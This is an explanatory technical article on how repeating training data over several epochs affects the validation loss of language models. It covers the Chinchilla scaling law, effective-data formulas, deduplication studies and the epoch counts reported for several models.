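# Repeated Data in Language Model Pretraining: Epochs, Validation Loss and Scaling Laws

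## What does it mean for repeated data to degrade validation loss?

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This produces a general-purpose "base model", which developers then refine for particular uses. Pretraining often takes more computing power than any other stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Large language models have usually been trained on most of their text about once. Computing power now grows faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times.

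Researchers disagree about how much repeated data degrades validation loss, partly because they use "degradation" to mean at least three different things. Distinguishing them requires a few terms and one formula.

### Tokens, epochs and compute

A model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on a corpus of about 16.2 billion words. This came to 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly ten tokens for every seven words.

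An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Let U be the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs, including the first, and D the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. Unique tokens are counted by position in the corpus, so each occurrence of the word "the" adds to U. Training on the whole corpus for R epochs gives D = R × U, so five epochs over 20 billion unique tokens make 100 billion training tokens. Papers differ in how they count passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) uses R with a subscript for only the passes after the first, so a value of 3 means four epochs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) counts all passes.

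A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Some papers leave out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into numbers the network can work with. This hardly matters for a large model, but most experiments on repetition use small ones. In the smallest model on Chai and Xiong's main grid, the table makes up more than half of the parameters.

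Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

and Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. The estimate ignores some work that depends on how much preceding text the model takes in at once, but it is good enough. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and came within about 10% every time. With repetition the formula becomes C = 6 × N × R × U. A fifth pass therefore costs exactly as much as the first, however little the model gains from it.

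### Why researchers measure loss on held-out text

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Averaging over many tokens gives a loss in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.5 nats per token means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 8%. Some papers use bits per byte instead, which allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. If a token averages four bytes, a difference of 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 nats per token.

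Validation loss is this average on text that the researchers kept out of training. (Many papers say "test loss", and the difference doesn't matter here.) When every token is new, held-out text is almost unnecessary, because the loss on a batch the model has never processed is already a fair estimate of its loss on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore use training loss. This no longer works when data is repeated. By the second pass, earlier updates have already fitted the parameters to the same passages, so training loss can fall because the model has memorised them. Fitting the training text at the expense of prediction on new text is called overfitting, and training loss can't reveal it. Muennighoff and colleagues report held-out loss for this reason. Chai and Xiong also removed training passages that exactly matched a passage in the test set.

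Users care about whether a model can answer questions or write code, but researchers measure loss because it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly enough for simple formulas to predict it. Lower loss also tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, which is the reason *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives for relying on it. The correlation is loose, however. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes models with similar pretraining loss that performed differently on reasoning tasks after further training. A gap of a few thousandths of a nat is weak evidence about how useful a model will be.

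### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they then trained to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The first term, E, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, because a model with few parameters can't represent every pattern in language, however well it is trained. B/D^b is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. These last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents a and b set how fast.

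All five constants come from fitting, and the published ones were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a figure and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, these give

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 nats per token.

Doubling the tokens to 40 billion lowers the loss to 2.450, and doubling them again lowers it to 2.389. The second doubling reduces the loss less than the first, although it requires twice as much additional compute, even though all the text is new. The example is also close to the best use of its compute. Since C = 6ND, a bigger model must train on fewer tokens for the same compute, and with the corrected constants the best balance is around 20 tokens per parameter when text is plentiful.

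The law assumes that every token is new, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived it for a single epoch over D data points. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, call this the data-abundance assumption. If D is 100 billion, the formula gives the same loss whether the model trains on 100 billion different tokens or on 20 billion different tokens used five times. Saying that repetition degrades validation loss means, at the least, that those two runs will reach different losses.

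### Three claims under one name

The statement that repeated data degrade validation loss can mean any of the following:

1. Shortfall: a run with repeats ends at a higher loss than the same model trained on equally many fresh tokens. The difference is the excess loss.
2. Diminishing returns: each further pass helps less than the one before.
3. Rise: a further pass leaves the loss higher than it was. The epoch count with the lowest loss is the turning point.

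The table below shows how a shortfall and diminishing returns can occur without a rise in loss. The model has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion unique training tokens. The losses for repeated text are invented, while those for fresh text come from the Chinchilla law with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column gives the effective data, which is the number of fresh tokens that would produce the same loss as the repeated run.

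| Epochs | Training tokens | Loss, repeated text | Loss, fresh text | Excess loss | Effective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.530 | 0 | 20 billion |
| 2 | 40 billion | 2.455 | 2.450 | 0.005 | 38 billion |
| 3 | 60 billion | 2.425 | 2.412 | 0.013 | 52 billion |
| 4 | 80 billion | 2.410 | 2.389 | 0.021 | 62 billion |
| 5 | 100 billion | 2.403 | 2.372 | 0.031 | 67 billion |

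From two epochs on, the repeated run has a higher loss than the fresh one, so there is a shortfall. The extra passes lower the loss by 0.075, 0.030, 0.015 and 0.007, so returns diminish. But the loss falls every time, and someone who read that repetition "degrades" this model and stopped after one epoch would miss an improvement of 0.127 nats.

The gains in the fresh column also shrink, so a shrinking gain per pass is not in itself evidence against repetition. The effective-data column corrects for this. Each extra pass processes 20 billion tokens, but because of repetition, successive passes are worth only about 18, 14, 10 and 5 billion fresh tokens.

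Chai and Xiong use the same idea to calculate the average value of a repeated token. They divide the effective data gained beyond U by the number of repeated tokens. For the five-epoch run, this gives (67 − 20)/(100 − 20), so a repeated token is worth 0.59 of a fresh token on average over the four extra passes. In the last pass, each token is worth only a quarter of a fresh token, so the average overstates the value of adding another pass.

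Now suppose that a sixth epoch raised the loss to 2.410, making five epochs the turning point. The six-epoch model would still be far better than the one-epoch model, and repetition would be worse than no repetition only if the loss climbed above 2.530. A rise implies a shortfall, given that more fresh text would have lowered the loss. But a shortfall can occur without a rise, so a paper that demonstrates only a shortfall has not shown that anyone should stop training earlier.

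The literature mixes these meanings. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, write of "multi-epoch degradation". Their basic comparison measures a shortfall, because it sets one run that uses about 34 billion tokens once against runs that repeat much smaller sets 64 or 256 times to reach the same total. The meaning of "overfitting" also varies. Kim and colleagues use it where too many epochs or parameters make the loss rise. Kaplan and colleagues measure it as the proportional gap between the loss with limited data and the loss with unlimited data, which is a kind of shortfall. They also stopped training once the test loss no longer improved, so their final figures could not show a rise. Muennighoff and colleagues let their runs continue to see how bad overfitting would get. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained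 Training*, do distinguish diminishing returns from a rising loss, and they object to earlier formulas that can express only diminishing returns.

Each row of the table should come from a separate run, because reading the turning point off one long training curve can put it in the wrong place. Developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, over the planned length of training, and a model does best when that schedule ends where training ends. The loss halfway through a ten-epoch run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned for five epochs.

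### Two baselines

Whether repeating data appears to help or hurt validation loss depends on the baseline. Chai and Xiong distinguish two baselines, both with the same model size as the repeated run. The data-matched baseline trains once on the same unique text, and the compute-matched baseline trains once on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run processed in total. The five-epoch model in the table has a loss 0.127 nats lower than the data-matched baseline, which used a fifth of the compute, and 0.031 nats higher than the compute-matched baseline.

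Which comparison is useful depends on whether a developer can get more data. A developer who has 20 billion tokens of a rare language and no prospect of more can't train the compute-matched baseline. They need to decide whether four more passes are worth the compute, and only the data-matched comparison helps with that. The compute-matched comparison measures how much lower the loss would be with new text in place of the repeats, which matters to someone deciding whether to license another archive or loosen a quality filter. Researchers can run it because they create the scarcity artificially, by restricting some models to part of a large corpus. The often-quoted finding that a few epochs do little harm concerns excess loss, so it belongs to the compute-matched comparison.

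### Repeating all of the corpus or part of it

The discussion so far has assumed that every text is repeated equally often. Muennighoff and colleagues design their experiments this way, always repeating all the data available to a model. In practice, a developer may repeat an encyclopedia several times and use most web pages once. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, but less than one full pass over the news and computer-code sources. The scaling law for fresh tokens therefore also comes from training that was only approximately free of repetition.

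For partial repetition, D = R × U no longer describes the run. Chai and Xiong let a fraction f of the training tokens come from a subset that the model sees r times, with everything else fresh. The number of unique tokens is then

U = D × (1 − f + f/r).

If a model trains on 100 billion tokens and a tenth of them come from a subset seen ten times, that subset holds 1 billion tokens, the fresh remainder holds 90 billion, and U is 91 billion. Dividing D by U gives an average of 1.1 epochs, even though the model has seen 1 billion of its tokens ten times. A run that spread the same amount of repetition evenly over the whole corpus would have the same average, but the two runs may not reach the same loss.

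## Why have language models been trained for about one epoch, and do they still?

In the late 2010s developers routinely repeated their training data dozens of times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists published counts of 100 epochs for OpenAI's first GPT model, 40 for Google's BERT and 70 to 120 for the Sparse Transformer. Within a few years most large models made roughly one pass over most of their text, mainly because text had become plentiful relative to computing power.

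### The argument for a single pass

Training GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could easily have collected more web pages for its 40-gigabyte corpus. Komatsuzaki therefore proposed using the same compute to train on new text. Ten epochs over a corpus take as much compute as one epoch over ten times as much text, but provide about a tenth of the variety. Fresh text also removes a major cause of overfitting, because memorising a passage doesn't help if the passage never appears again. Developers can then stop using regularisation techniques, which discourage memorisation but slow learning. One of these is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

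The main experiment used a model with 45 million parameters and subsets of the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of sentences from news commentary. One version of the model made ten passes over 45 million tokens, processing 450 million tokens in 65,000 steps. Another trained only on fresh text and matched the first version's best loss after about 20,000 steps, or about 140 million tokens, which Komatsuzaki called a speed-up of 3.3. The speed-up was also 3.3 for a model with 128 million parameters, but only 1.9 for one with 18 million. Over the first five epochs, the three speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 2.6. Adjusting the model size as well brought the combined speed-up to between 3.3 and 5.1, and Komatsuzaki guessed that models like BERT and GPT-2 might become ten times cheaper to train.

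These conditions were unfavorable to repeated data. The main model had one unique token per parameter, compared with about 20 in a compute-optimal run today. The 18-million-parameter model had 2.5, the most of the three, and lost the least from repetition. The experiment shows a large shortfall after ten epochs in tiny models with very little text, but it is weak evidence about two or three epochs over a corpus that is large for the model.

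### How much text did a model need?

A few months later, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on subsets of their corpus, WebText2, that ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 22 billion or so. With 10% dropout, the penalty for having limited data depended almost entirely on one ratio, N^0.74/U. A model eight times as large therefore needs only about five times as much text to keep the penalty constant. To keep it within 0.02, about the difference between two runs with different random seeds, a developer needs

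U ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For 1 billion parameters this comes to 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2.

This formula doesn't include the number of epochs, and the experiments ran for more than one. The standard run lasted 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total, which is almost six passes over WebText2. Kaplan and colleagues saw no overfitting on the full corpus, except possibly in their largest models, so their results don't count against training for a few epochs. But the results also can't show whether fresh data would have done better, because the runs that stood in for unlimited data repeated the corpus too.

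The paper's advice on how to spend compute was a different reason to favour a single pass. Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss levelled off. Ten times as much compute called for about five times as many parameters but only about twice as much text, so a developer would rarely need to repeat any of it. The researchers noticed that, under their formulas, very large models would eventually overfit even on fresh data, because the text needed to prevent overfitting grew faster with compute than the text an efficient run would process. They took this as a sign that the formulas would break down at or before about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

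When text is plentiful and of even quality, training on new text is better than making a second pass over old text. Both take the same compute per token, and a repeated token helps less than a new one, so new text is the better choice even if the exact difference is unknown.

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla law raised the demand for text in 2022. If the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter, ten times as much compute requires about 3.2 times as much text instead of twice as much. But the law assumes fresh text, so developers who ran short couldn't use it to decide what to do.

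### Duplicates inside a single pass

A model can see the same text many times in a single epoch, because the web contains many copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four English datasets for duplicates. Passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the training data made up 7.2% of tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 19.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's creators had already removed duplicate paragraphs.

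Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, for about two epochs each, and had every model generate text without a prompt. After the first epoch, 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original data belonged to long passages copied word for word from C4, compared with less than 0.2% for the models trained on deduplicated data. Removing duplicates didn't make the models worse at prediction. Smaller models trained on the three versions performed about equally well on validation text that had no copy in the training set. On Wikipedia text, the large model trained without exact duplicates had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) almost 3 points lower than the large model trained on the original C4.

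Uncontrolled duplicates also distort validation loss. C4's training set contained near-copies of 4.6% of the validation examples, so a model could score well on those examples by memorising the copies.

These findings are a good reason to clean a corpus, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a second epoch. Accidental copying is extremely uneven, with most text occurring once and some advertisements and templates occurring thousands of times, whereas a second epoch doubles everything equally. In the experiment, adding a second epoch changed the copied share far less than deduplication did. The share fell from 1.9% to 1.6% for the original data and rose from 0.19% to 0.26% for the version without near-duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages with up to about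 100 copies, but not of those with more, probably because any filter misses some near-copies.

### "One epoch" was an average

OpenAI had enough web text to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, without using any passage twice. It chose not to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives the mixture for its 300 billion training tokens:

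| Source | Epochs | Share of training | Size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1, a collection of online books | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered web pages | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2, a second book collection | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

The columns don't quite agree. For example, 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes over WebText2. The run used less than half of Common Crawl but went over Wikipedia three times. About a third of the training tokens came from sources that the model saw roughly two to three times, and about a fifth were repeats. OpenAI's researchers described this as accepting a little overfitting in exchange for better data. They thought some text was better than other text, whereas the simple argument for fresh text assumes that all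 text is equally good.

Other developers also repeated data. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) trained a replica of a smaller GPT-3 model for 300 billion tokens on a dataset of 112 billion, an average of 2.7 epochs. Chinchilla trained for 1.24 epochs on its largest source, a web collection that supplied 45% of its tokens. Including the extra passes over Wikipedia, roughly a tenth of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were repeats. The runs used to fit the Chinchilla scaling law were much shorter. The longest, at 500 billion tokens, would have made about 1.2 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over every other source.

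### Galactica

Meta went further and repeated an entire corpus on purpose. *Galactica* (2022) describes a family of models for science, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, that Meta trained on 450 billion tokens. The curated corpus held only 106 billion tokens, so the models made about 4.25 passes over it. Validation loss kept falling through four epochs at every model size. After four passes, the largest model also showed no sign of overfitting on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks. This surprised the developers because earlier research had suggested that repeated tokens could harm performance.

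At the start of the fifth epoch, the validation loss of the 120-billion-parameter model rose on every source, and the developers stopped training. It isn't clear that the loss would have kept rising. In the two largest models, it had levelled off or risen for a while in earlier epochs before falling again, and this pattern grew stronger with each epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues later argued that the rise was too small to justify stopping, and that more epochs could have helped.

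Galactica is valuable evidence because of its size. The largest model had less than one unique token per parameter and still improved for four epochs, with dropout and weight decay to limit overfitting. This counts against the idea that a second or third pass makes a large model worse. It doesn't show how much less a model learns from repeated data than from new data, because Meta had no compute-matched baseline, meaning the same model trained on 450 billion different tokens of similar scientific text. The developers suspected that the quality of the corpus or the nature of scientific writing might explain the result, but they left the question open.

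### What developers do now

Four recent reports on open models are detailed enough to show how often developers repeat text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium built with public funding. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models called Loopie, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model designed so that outsiders can audit its training.

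| Model | Source | Tokens processed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | *Olmo 3* | 5.5 trillion in the main stage | Just under one pass over a mix that already contains copies, with a cap of about 7 |
| Soofi S | Droste and colleagues | 26.7 trillion in all | In the first stage, 2–6 epochs for the best web text, none for medium-quality text, 8.4 for one German source |
| Loopie 20B and 6B | *Loop the Loopies!* | 2.28 trillion in the first stage | 4 epochs over 570 billion tokens |
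| OPEN-1B | *OPEN-1B* | 400 billion | 0.89 epochs for every source |

Only OPEN-1B comes close to a true single pass, but two of its web collections overlap, and the developers did not remove near-copies between them.

A model trained for "one epoch" can still see the same data several times. Olmo 3's training schedule covers one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, but the mixture already contains repeats. The developers repeated 137 billion tokens of code to make 409 billion, or three copies on average, and 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages to make 152 billion, or about 4.5 copies. General web text shrank from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. Before repeating any web pages, the developers removed duplicates aggressively, which cut the number of web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. They then repeated the pages that a quality classifier had ranked highest, up to a cap of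 seven copies that they chose by experiment. A single cap is unlikely to suit all data, since *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repeats differs substantially among high-quality domains.

For the first and longest stage of training Soofi S, Droste and colleagues turned about 16.4 trillion tokens of raw text into a pool of 23 trillion. The model processed 20 trillion of these. They repeated code from web pages three times and mathematical web text four times. Some of the repeated text was machine-written, including rephrased versions of good web pages. The German source was repeated for 8.4 epochs because good native German text is much scarcer than English. But they also had large pools of medium-quality English text and used none of it, because they preferred to repeat the better material. In the next stage they mostly cut the repeated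 sources to one epoch or replaced them with fresh ones.

The Loopie developers give the same reason for their four epochs, citing their own earlier finding that repeated training on high-quality text can beat a single pass over a larger but worse corpus. So developers repeat text when they run out of fresh text, and also when what remains is so poor that they would rather reuse good text. These are design decisions rather than controlled tests, so a model's success doesn't prove that its epoch counts were the best ones.

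Other reports, such as those on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, describe the training mixture without giving epoch counts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) sorts the training text into fifteen categories, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that better datasets receive more weight. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model switched to a mixture that favours quality after about 15 trillion tokens, or 75% of pretraining, which implies about 20 trillion in total. Readers can calculate a source's epoch count from its share of the mixture only if the developer also publishes the source's size.

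Most developers disclose less than this. Droste and colleagues write that most releases include the model's weights but little about training beyond a total token count. Readers can't tell from that total how much text a developer repeated. The epoch counts in the table come from unusually open projects, and practice at the largest commercial laboratories may differ.

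## How close is a repeated token to a fresh one over the first few epochs?

For about the first four epochs, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a fresh one. Meta's earlier Galactica model kept improving for four epochs, but Meta never trained a compute-matched baseline on fresh data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained such baselines. Their largest model, trained for four epochs, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on four times as much unique text.

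This work offers two rules of thumb. Repeated data is almost as good as fresh data for up to about four epochs, and repetition beyond about sixteen brings little further gain. The first rule is based on direct comparisons between models, while the second depends on a fitted formula and is much less certain.

### The experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with roughly 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on text from C4. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some small models made as many as 1,500 passes over their data. The project took about 3 million GPU-hours.

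Each run repeated its full dataset and reshuffled it after every epoch. The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, which limits the risk that one model got better text than another. The learning-rate schedule matched the length of each run, and the researchers did not stop a run when its validation loss rose.

The experiments measured the effect of repetition by fixing the model size and the number of training tokens and varying only how much of the text was unique. They covered three model sizes, with eight amounts of unique text at each. The table shows six of the eight.

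| Parameters | Training tokens | Unique tokens at 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 7 epochs | 14 epochs | 44 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 55 billion | 28 billion | 14 billion | 9 billion | 4 billion | 1.25 billion |
| 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 84 billion | 42 billion | 21 billion | 12 billion | 6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 8.7 billion | 178 billion | 178 billion | 88 billion | 44 billion | 25 billion | 13 billion | 4 billion |

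All these models processed about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio. At four epochs, they had about five unique tokens per parameter, whereas Komatsuzaki's main model had one unique token per parameter and made ten passes. This difference explains much of the large penalty Komatsuzaki found.

At every model size, models trained on less unique text ended with a higher validation loss. Their training loss was lower, as one would expect from memorisation. The differences in validation loss were small up to about four epochs and then grew. At 44 epochs, validation loss began to rise partway through training.

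The group repeated the comparison on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text, and found the same pattern. Meta had stopped training Galactica when its loss rose at the start of the fifth epoch. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for seven epochs on OSCAR showed similar jumps at the start of its third and fourth epochs, but its loss soon resumed falling each time. During training, the researchers measured that model's loss on only about 2 million tokens at a time, so some of the jumps may be noise.

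C4 contains many duplicates, so even the "single-epoch" models saw some text repeatedly. To check whether this mattered, the group trained several 146-million-parameter models on a heavily deduplicated version of C4. The same epoch count gave the lowest loss with and without the duplicates. This is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about the gap between repeated and fresh data at four epochs.

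### Are four epochs free?

Lovelace and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law to this study's single-epoch runs, which gives a rough way to convert the 0.5% gap in loss into tokens. The refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.34 nats per token for the 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion fresh tokens, so the repeated run's loss was about 0.012 nats higher. The same model would have reached that higher loss with about 157 billion fresh tokens. The repeated run had 44 billion unique tokens, so its 134 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss about as much as 113 billion fresh ones would have, which makes each worth about 0.85 of a fresh token.

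The data-matched comparison shows that extra passes still help a developer who is short of text. On the same curve, one pass over 44 billion tokens gives a loss of about 2.51. Four passes lower it to about 2.35, and this reduction is 93% of what the same amount of additional fresh text would have achieved.

Repeating text for four epochs gives slightly higher loss than training on the same amount of fresh text, so the common summary "four epochs are free" is too strong. Muennighoff and colleagues call the change in loss "negligible" in their abstract, but they also report that single-epoch models consistently had the best loss for their compute. In the example above, the repeated run used about 13% more compute than the model would have needed to reach the same loss on fresh text. That is a modest amount of extra compute if no more text is available, but it is wasted if the developer has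 unused text of equal quality.

The researchers sometimes treat four epochs as equal to four times the unique data. They found that Python code could replace up to half of the training text without lowering a 4.2-billion-parameter model's average score on natural-language tasks. They therefore suggest doubling a dataset with code and repeating the mixture for four epochs, which they expect to be "just as good" as eight times more unique data. By their formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 times the unique data, so the combined multiplier would be about 7.5.

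### Did repetition affect performance on tasks?

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested the models on 19 language tasks, including question answering, common-sense reasoning and summarisation. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 100. These are the averages for the models trained on C4, leaving out the five-epoch runs:

| Parameters | 1 epoch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 44 |
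|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 4.2 billion | 22.1 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 8.7 billion | 26.2 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

These tests give no evidence that four epochs hurt performance, but fourteen or more clearly did. The tests are noisy, though. The largest model appears to do much worse after three epochs than after four, which repetition is unlikely to explain. Most of that dip comes from a single task with only 56 questions, on which the model scored 7.6 after one epoch, −15.2 after three and 17.9 after four. Without that task, the gap between one and three epochs shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.7.

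The smaller models give steadier averages because the group trained each of them five times with different random seeds. The one hint of early harm among them is the 2.8-billion-parameter OSCAR model, whose score fell from 19.4 after one epoch to 18.2 after four, a drop of about twice its statistical uncertainty. The largest OSCAR model's score rose slightly, from 23.1 to 23.7. I expect tests like these to miss the effect of a 0.5% change in loss, so the task scores rule out a large penalty at four epochs but not a small one.

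### The effective-data formula

To predict what happens at other epoch counts, Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Call that fraction δ. The first pass is worth U fresh tokens, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. Adding up R passes gives the effective data, D':

D' = U + U × (1 − δ)/δ × (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))

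Now write R* for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and the sum becomes

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

D' replaces D in the Chinchilla law. With one epoch, the exponential equals 1, so the second term vanishes and D' equals U. The researchers fitted R* to 182 runs and got 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

The formula gives early repeats almost full value because the losses have had little time to compound. For small R, D' is approximately

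R × U − U × (R − 1)²/(2R*)

The first term is the number of tokens processed, and the second is the shortfall, which grows with the square of the number of extra passes. When R* is 15, the shortfall is about 0.03U after two epochs and 0.3U after four.

After many epochs the exponential approaches zero and D' levels off at U × (1 + R*), or about 16U. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the formula to compare two kinds of language model, describes this as a saturation point that even infinite compute can't pass.

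Suppose a developer has 1 trillion unique tokens. With R* rounded to 15, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 8 trillion | 6.6 trillion | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 0.63 | 0.38 |
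| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The sixteen-epoch rule marks the point where the number of extra passes equals R*. The researchers call R* roughly a "half-life", but the term fits only loosely, because at that point the average repeated token is worth 63% of a fresh one and a token in the next pass only about 36%. The curve is smooth, with no sudden change at the sixteenth epoch. Going from 16 to 40 epochs takes two and a half times as much compute and adds 4.4 trillion effective tokens. With the researchers' constants, this shrinks the data term of the loss by about 12%, whereas the same amount of fresh text would shrink it by 28%.

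A trillion tokens is also far beyond the experiments. The largest dataset the group repeated four times in the fixed-compute comparison had 44 billion tokens. The formula assumes that four epochs are worth the same multiple of U whether U is a million or a trillion, and that may be wrong. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies this multiple mathematically in linear regression, a much simpler model, and argues that it grows with the size of the dataset. If language models behave the same way, the table underestimates the value of repeating large corpora.

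### How reliable is the figure of 15?

The full formula also discounts parameters beyond the number that would be compute-optimal for one pass over the unique text, which complicates the meaning of R*. This second discount has the same form as the first, with a constant of 5.3 in place of 15.4. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model at four epochs, the formula gives about 166 billion effective tokens but only about 7.2 billion effective parameters. Together the two discounts predict a loss 0.7% above the single-epoch run, reasonably close to the measured 0.5%. The parameter discount accounts for nearly three quarters of the predicted gap.

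When a model is large for its unique data, D' therefore overstates the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss, because the formula attributes part of the harm from repetition to the model's size. This is why a repeated token is worth about 0.85 of a fresh one over four epochs in the measured runs, but 0.91 in the table.

R* can change a lot without making the formula fit much worse, as the alternatives that Muennighoff and colleagues tried on the same 182 runs show. The published version explains 78% of the variation in loss, compared with 14% for the Chinchilla law with repeats counted as fresh. A version that discounts only the data explains 74%, with an R* of 2.9. A version that uses the original sum instead of the exponential approximation explains 81%, and its δ of about 0.01 corresponds to an R* of about 95.

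Lovelace and colleagues traced part of the problem to the constants for fresh text. The original fit took them from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4 instead of from the study's own runs, which used a different tokenizer and different code. These constants explain only 71% of the variation among the study's 29 single-epoch models, which saw no repeated data, while refitted constants explain 99%. Any error in the curve for fresh text distorts the discounts, because the fit adjusts them to compensate.

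Lovelace and colleagues refitted R* to these runs and to their own. Among their own runs in this fit, the models that repeated data had 25 million to 500 million parameters and made up to 16 passes over at most 800 million unique tokens. The next table shows what each estimate implies, as a multiple of U.

| Fit | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, published formula | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
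| Same runs, without the approximation | about 95 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |
| Same runs, only data discounted | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, same study's runs with a new curve for fresh text | 38.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 39.7 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, own runs, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, own runs, strong weight decay | 14.3 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 15.3 |

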